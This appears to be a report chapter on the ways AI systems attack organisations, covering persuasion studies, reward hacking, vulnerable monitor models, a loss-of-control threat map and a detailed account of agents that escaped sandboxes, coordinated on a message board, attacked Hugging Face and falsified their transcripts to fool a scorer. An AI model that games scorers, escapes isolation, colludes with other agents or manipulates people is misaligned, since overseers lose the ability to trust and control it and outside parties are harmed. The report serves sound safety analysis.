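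In a post on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, many of them running on cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), and it believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

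That is a strong argument for doing the basics well, but it concerns attackers who mostly lacked the best models. The Zero Energy results, published a week later, involved newly devised techniques against a network with many of the recommended protections. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. Many organisations will find that advice hard to follow, given how long patching takes now.

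### People using AI and AI acting on its own

People were responsible for the attacks that the NCSC described. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI told the models to break in, and in Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners asked the models to look for flaws. These results show what a misaligned AI could do with software, but not whether it would try.

There is much less evidence about what models do without such instructions. It includes cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during exercises and OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July, a hack that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls inadvertent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. In each case, people had given the models a task, and the models went beyond what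 those people had allowed.

AISI ran its capability tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so its results are a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. This caveat matters less when the adversary is the AI itself, because developers build those safeguards mainly to make a model refuse harmful requests, and nobody knows how far they would restrain a model pursuing its own goal.

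The remedies also differ. Exposing less to the internet helps keep outsiders away but does little to stop a company's own agent. Patching software promptly works against both, since either can exploit an old flaw. In Zero Energy, the models started without an account. A misaligned agent in a real company would already have one, so in this respect the test was harder for the models than the situation that most concerns the company's defenders.

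## Human judgement and institutions

The administrators who run a company's systems are part of its attack surface. They create accounts and grant access, often because someone has asked and given a plausible reason, so an adversary who can influence them can get things done that it has no permission to do itself. The company can't fix this weakness with a software patch, as it could a flaw in its mail server.

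An AI's communication with people is hard to close off as an attack surface because its useful work depends on it. An agent that summarises documents or recommends suppliers has to send people text, and they have to act on some of it. Training can make staff more careful, but it doesn't change everyone in the same way, as a software update does for machines, and people forget what they learned, get tired and change jobs. The differences between people also help defenders. An argument that convinces one administrator may fail with the next, who may also warn the others, whereas a software flaw is present in every copy of the program.

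### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and inducement

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Persuasion, which people can in principle resist, may be rational or manipulative. *Rational persuasion* relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. *Manipulation* exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide. *Deception* is the kind of manipulation that gives someone a false belief.

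Their scheme has no separate heading for ordinary *inducement*, which means offering people something they want if they do something in return. Inducement belongs on the list because it works even on people who are well informed and thinking clearly. The table shows how a supplier might use each kind of influence to win an order from a manager.

| Kind of influence | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
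| Rational persuasion | Shows that its prices are lower |
| Manipulation | Plays on the manager's fear of looking out of date |
| Deception | Claims a safety certificate it doesn't have |
| Inducement | Offers a discount on large orders |
| Coercion | Threatens to publish the manager's private messages |
| Exploitation | Charges double because nobody else can deliver in time |

The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments was coercion, and the fake polls in Google DeepMind's city-planning scenario were deception. Other cases are harder to classify, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation in practice.

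Suppose an AI is advising a town council on whether to build a bypass. It knows ten good arguments for the road and ten against. It wants the road built, for reasons it doesn't disclose, and predicts that one councillor will respond to the figures on road deaths. It gives her only those figures, which are accurate and relevant.

Under the 2024 definition, this looks like rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and the AI's goals are not transparent. Whether it has manipulated the councillor depends on whether leaving out the other side misrepresents the facts. It does if she asked for a balanced briefing, but probably not if she asked for the case in favour.

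A good human adviser also talks about what the listener cares about. But the adviser would drop the argument if they learned the road was a bad idea, while the AI would keep using it as long as it worked. The councillor can't see that difference in the text, and fact-checking wouldn't reveal it because every sentence would pass.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people agree with a statement before and after they talk to an AI or another person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some debated another participant and others debated GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political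 affiliation.

When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the facts, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of human opponents.

This evidence that an AI gains from tailoring its arguments is weaker than it first appeared. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with the facts still beat people, but the experiment can't establish that the facts were the reason.

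A much larger study suggests that personal information adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Personalisation added only 0.43 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

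The more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims made under such conditions were inaccurate.

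However, when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. If so, correcting an AI's errors would make its listeners better informed without doing much to reduce its influence.

One part of the study resembles the case of the bypass. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, and the system searched for the reply most likely to change a person's opinion by sending the highest-scoring one. This method made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for inaccurate claims.

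By 2026, AI was more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, and had weeks to prepare.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
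| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In a separate experiment, AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

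### From opinions to actions

An adversary usually needs someone to act, for example by approving a request, and may not need to change that person's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people to act in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions that people signed with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

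The settings that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Focusing on facts, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of the risk to an organisation, where the easiest person to influence may be one already inclined to say yes.

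The result was similar for donations. In the 2026 contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by about 21p. Signing a petition and giving away pennies are small acts, though, and neither could put anyone's job at risk.

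Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and in some conversations they also told it to use manipulative methods. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used such methods did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative phrases in an AI's messages would therefore be a poor way for defenders to measure its influence. Results also differed between countries and topics, so these figures may not hold in an office.

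### Steering choices without arguments

An AI can also influence people without saying anything to them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple games. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The program controlled when each square would carry a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People still chose the square the program was steering them toward 70% of the time.

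In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. By changing only the order of the symbols, the program raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. In the third, an investment game, people decided how much money to entrust to the program. The program learned to earn more from them than a program with the goal of a fair outcome did.

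The programs had practised on a model of human behaviour built from records of earlier players. Like Eurisko with its simulated fleets, they could fail any number of times without alerting anyone. The practice carried over to real people even though the simulation was imperfect. In the first game, the program steered its simulated player 76% of the time and real people nearly as often.

These games were far simpler than any workplace, and the program controlled almost everything that mattered in them. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency. A later paper, *Attractor Inversion*, proposes a way to audit reward systems for this kind of steering and applies it to two of the same kinds of game.

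### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence for scepticism comes from an experiment in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some of the other users had one openly persuasive conversation about it at the end.

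Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, those effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the experiment was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07. This is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

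Users also resisted a little. Those in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people generally became more convinced of the side they had argued, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to personal information about them.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

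These are strong reasons to doubt that a chatbot could quietly change a country's politics, but weaker reasons for a company to feel safe. Persuasion that wears off within days could still last long enough for someone to approve a payment. And although few people discuss basic income with a chatbot, an employee who asks an AI which supplier to choose has already given it an opportunity to influence that choice.

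A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed the chatbot to present a favourable view to some and a balanced view to the rest. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion thus worked better when the subject was already under discussion.

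### Finding the most receptive person

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, many of them to copies of the same model, so even a very small average effect can involve many people. One percent of 100 million is a million. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

Some of these people also regard the AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't show which led to the other. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

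There is little direct evidence that people give more weight to advice from an AI they consider a friend, though it would be natural to expect this. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four weeks of paid use is also a poor proxy for friendship.

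An adversary that can choose whom to approach may not care about its average effect on people. Suppose one person in 500 would do what an AI asked. An AI that approached 1,000 people would then have an 86% chance of finding at least one such person. This is the best reply to the sceptics, because the average effect in an experiment could be close to zero even if one participant was the person the adversary needs.

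The reply works only if that person can do what the adversary wants. If only three people can authorise a payment, the chance that at least one of them would agree is 0.6%. Anyone approached could also report the attempt, and the AI may not know in advance who is receptive. The small benefit from personalisation suggests that the models tested in 2025 made little use of what they knew about a listener, although tailoring an argument to someone is a different task from finding a receptive person.

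In all of these experiments, researchers gave the AI its goal, and none let it choose its targets. None tested people with real authority over an employer's money or systems, offered people payment for doing something improper, or followed a relationship that had lasted for years. Some of these gaps exist for good ethical reasons, since a realistic test might do real harm. But because of them, nobody knows how large the effect would be in the cases that matter most to a defender.

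### Institutions that rely on AI advice

Institutions protect themselves from one person's bad judgement by asking several people. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem with a proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If both rely on the same AI's summary, and the summary leaves the problem out, both will probably miss it, and their two signatures will in effect represent only one review.

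*Position (2025)*, a paper on decisions that people and AI make together, points out that how much people rely on an AI depends on its past performance, so this kind of reliance tends to grow when the AI performs well. This is sensible with an honest adviser but much less safe with a misaligned one, which might give excellent advice on every question except the few that affect its own goal. Its good record on the other questions would be accurate, but it would mislead people about whether to trust the AI on those few.

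AI advice is also harder to inspect than a list of search results. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes how a chatbot merges many sources into one account, settles their disagreements and suggests what to do next. The reader can't easily see what the chatbot left out. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. Researchers have steered people's decisions by altering the explanations that accompany AI recommendations, often without people noticing anything wrong.

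Sometimes an institution lets an AI make decisions itself. A company might allow an agent to reorder stock, choose between job applicants or pay invoices below a certain amount. The agent then doesn't need to persuade anyone to approve those decisions, because the company has already given it the authority to make them. If the company limits only the size of each payment, an agent that can approve £500 at a time can still spend £50,000 in 100 payments.

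Permission to spend money also gives an agent influence over people outside the company. A contractor who receives a properly authorised order has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI thought of it, and can fulfil it in good faith. The contractor may also have skills, licences or equipment that the AI lacks. Ordinary payments and contracts leave records, so the company has a better chance of discovering misuse than it would with a private conversation. But it may lose that advantage if it has another copy of the same agent check those records.

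## Tests, training and other AI systems

When a company has one copy of an agent check another copy's work, the checker becomes part of the attack surface. AI developers also rely on programs to grade a model's work in training, on other models to screen its training data and monitor its behavior, and on older models to help build newer ones. A misaligned AI that could influence these systems might change how people judge it, or what its successors are like, without breaking into a computer.

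### Earning a score without doing the task

Developers train agents partly by trial and error. An agent attempts a task many times, a *scorer* (a program, model or person) grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can usually measure only the score, so this happens whether or not the behaviour does what they want.

*Reward hacking* means earning the score without doing the task, by finding an x with a high S(x) and a low V(x). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. *Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the score, to replace S with something easier to satisfy. The boat-racing AI would have been tampering if it had rewritten the game's points counter.

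A better test can stop a hack, but preventing tampering requires keeping the scorer and its records out of the AI's reach. A student who copies the answers is hacking, while one who changes the marks in the teacher's book is tampering. Some cheating falls between the two, such as handing in an invented lab notebook, which leaves the marking scheme alone but corrupts the evidence it depends on.

Training can make reward hacking worse. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It found a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high score. Elaborate cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI looks for such hacks and patches them, but an agent still seeking a high score can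 move to the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Models that check other models

Nobody could grade millions of attempts by hand, so developers often use other models to grade and inspect them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, called these models "helper" systems and argued that they were a weak point in most plans for making advanced AI safe. A helper, like almost any machine learning system, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the AI it checks may search for them. If that AI finds bad behaviour that the helper approves, training on the helper's grades will reinforce that behaviour.

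FAR.AI researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs, which are built to withstand an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit.

The essay rated the risk as high for helpers whose grades train the main AI, because training directly rewards fooling them. It rated the risk as low to medium for helpers that only inspect the AI, since the AI gets no reward for fooling them and can't practise on them. But developers can still end up selecting for an AI that fools an inspector if they abandon every training run the inspector flags, because the runs they keep will include any that happened to fool it.

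FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI powerful enough to transform society arrived, a 45% chance that someone would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. These odds and the risk ratings were subjective, and most of the evidence came from image classifiers and games. Nasr and colleagues have since strengthened the case that language models are easy to exploit by using adaptive attackers to beat most of the 12 defences they tested. But those attackers were not the models the defences were meant to check.

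METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI helpers that made mistakes without any known attack on them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were studying the Hugging Face break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly extremely long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

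In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The helper that wrote this up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second helper, reviewing the case, thought the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change. METR noticed no deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out, and GPT-5.6 Sol was helping to investigate an attack in which copies of it had taken part.

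OpenAI's monitoring models did better. OpenAI later ran them on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But this was an easier test than the one FAR.AI had in mind, because the agents had been trying to fool a scorer rather than these monitors. The monitors read a model's written reasoning, which METR says OpenAI tries not to use as a training signal, so they are closer to FAR.AI's inspectors than to its graders.

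### Passing a flaw on to the next model

An intruder who alters a program affects that program and whatever depends on it. An AI that helps with AI research could affect the goals of the models that replace it. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out ways in which people could lose control of AI like this. The map applies to an AI that meets three conditions:

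- Its developer uses it for AI research and development.
- It is highly capable.
- It is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it takes covert actions in pursuit of its own goals.

Leading companies already use AI extensively in their research, and some of their leaders talk of automating individual researchers by 2028. The condition about scheming is much harder to check, because a scheming AI would hide its intentions. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the AI could carry out every step perfectly or unnoticed. The map covers only pathways in which the AI acts directly, not those in which it persuades a person to act for it. It draws on published scenarios and Apollo's expertise, so it describes what could happen and isn't evidence that any of it has.

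A model can influence its successors when developers use it to generate training data for them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

A model can have this influence even if its developer never releases it. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was not intended for production. But under the terms of the investigation, the investigators could not examine whether the model might eventually have influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

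### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents that can exchange messages also become part of one another's attack surface. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides what can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and all three happened in the summer of 2026. Agents miscoordinate when they share an aim but get in each other's way, conflict when their aims clash, and collude when they cooperate in ways that people don't want.

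OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, with no general access to the internet, but the trouble had already begun in training.

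| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices signs of both. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. |
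| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face. |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest. |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses it. |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board quickly took part. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI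 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent that ran into difficulty passed its notes to another with a larger computing budget, which then sent out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also coordinated badly at times, as when one group ignored requests to pause and held up another group's work. A few agents refused to join, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

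Agents could also talk each other into actions they had doubts about. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although neither had the authority to approve it.

### An attack to find out about a scorer

According to METR's later investigation, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had given their goal as stealing the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym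 and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

OpenAI still lists the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, and this may well be how it began. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents kept going for days after they had the answers.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of these agents could have received full marks by submitting the answer it already had. Instead, they attacked another company to learn about a check that OpenAI wasn't running. A defender who listed every component of OpenAI's test would have missed this check because it wasn't part of the test.

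The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained deliberately false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. METR saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite its past record by 13 July. The agents almost always said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

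### What the investigators could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the origins of the behaviour in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The seven agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

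METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the report. It also admits that while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Any bias probably makes the report milder, as with METR's May risk report.

In July, METR had said a thorough investigation would let outsiders run the models involved and search their training data, The Decoder reported. The investigators could do neither with the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

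The report therefore gives much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they were disposed to do it. The investigators had access to over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board for the period. The public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about what happened in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company's 37-page account, which covers the period before the attack and the days after it.

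### Openings that a standard list would miss

The table sorts the openings in the incident by whether a standard security list, such as MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, would lead a defender to look for them.

| Opening | On a standard list? | Its part in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a shared internal service | Yes | Let agents out of their isolation |
| Credentials exposed on the internet | Yes | Gave access to Hugging Face accounts |
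| A vulnerable application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform | Yes | Served as a base for the attack |
| Unknown flaws in Hugging Face's servers | Yes, as a type | Let agents reach further inside |
| Records of the agents' actions | Yes, as logs | Became a target because a scorer might read them |
| Shared storage | Partly | Became a message board |
| The scorer | No | Gave agents a reason to attack |
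| Tasks with no solution | No | Led agents to look for ways to cheat |
| Requests from other agents | No | Drew in agents with no other reason to take part |

The agents got in through the familiar openings, several of which a good security review might have found. The other openings gave so many agents a reason to get in and a way to work together. A test designer would normally regard an unsolvable task as a nuisance that lowers scores and has no bearing on security.

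Shared storage is a borderline case. Lampson listed it in 1973 as a possible leak, but he had in mind a program reporting to its owner. On OpenAI's systems, the programs at both ends were agents that could plan and act on what they read. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating this way grew out of training that let agents work in teams.

### A warning about agents or a badly run test?

There is good evidence that the test itself was largely to blame. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

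(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents assigned these programs had no honest way to succeed, and their training had left them little inclined to stop.

OpenAI also ran the test without many of the protections it gives its customers. It later found, in the same kind of test, that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise the systems around it by a factor of more than 100. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

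Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) take this argument furthest in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", since harmful shortcuts are the logical result of giving a system a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. In their view, talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its model. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends.

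Their warning about written reasoning weakens METR's account of the motive, though the agents' actions also support it. Their point about blame is reasonable, but responsibility is a separate question from whether this will happen again. If a company builds a system that attacks others when it gets stuck, those others need to defend themselves whether the model or the management is at fault.

Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work. A customer may ask an agent to recover a file that no longer exists or meet a deadline that has already passed. Agents that look for ways to cheat when given such requests would also cause problems outside OpenAI's laboratory. METR's 44 earlier incidents involved agents from several developers, and METR mentions in its new report that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

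Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough at this scale. If 1,000 agents in a large test would otherwise attack the systems around them, cutting that number by a factor of 100 still leaves ten, and a single agent started the board that about 1,200 came to use. The remaining agents might be less willing to join in, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how a large group would behave. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

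The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The agents looked for another way to succeed because their tasks were impossible, and they found one because their isolation was weak. Neither explanation covers why hundreds of agents chose to cheat together rather than report that the tasks were broken. The most likely cause is that their training had rewarded elaborate cheating.

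CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the technical account, says the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's remedies address both. It is building more isolated sandboxes and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests and training that involve tool use. It is also rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

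### The UN panel, Congress and the courts

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts whose first thematic brief was about this incident. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglected basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". It also raises the graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

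Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. These conditions are similar to the motive, means and opportunity that METR uses.

In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel also points out that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, but makes no recommendations. Tucker and colleagues complain that it includes too little about corporate liability.

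American officials have concentrated on what OpenAI did. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded information from the company in September. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, chairman Josh Hawley argued for the ordinary rule that "if you break it, you pay for it". He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

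Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed the day before. The nonprofit asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

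On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

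OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a fair objection to being singled out, but it also supports the view that the incident was a warning about agents in general.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about all of them. If the figures are right, outside researchers have had no chance to study more than 50 incidents. Their details could help show how often agents behave this way when the tasks are possible and the isolation is sound.

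## Physical systems and material resources

The agents that attacked Hugging Face copied data and took over computers. To have a physical effect, such as cutting off a town's water, software needs either a machine it can command or a person who will do the work. The attack surface therefore includes machinery that accepts commands over a network, as well as ordinary ways of getting things done remotely, such as placing an order or paying a contractor.

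### Pumps and the computers that run them

Water treatment plants rely on small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers. A controller reads sensors, such as one that measures the level in a tank, and switches pumps and valves according to its program. An intruder who can command the controller can move water without going near the plant, but can't turn a valve that only works by hand or hold shut a relief valve that opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. The effects of the same digital access could therefore range from a nuisance to ruinous, depending on which manual controls and mechanical safeguards a plant has.

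The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Like factories, they can't easily stop to update their equipment.

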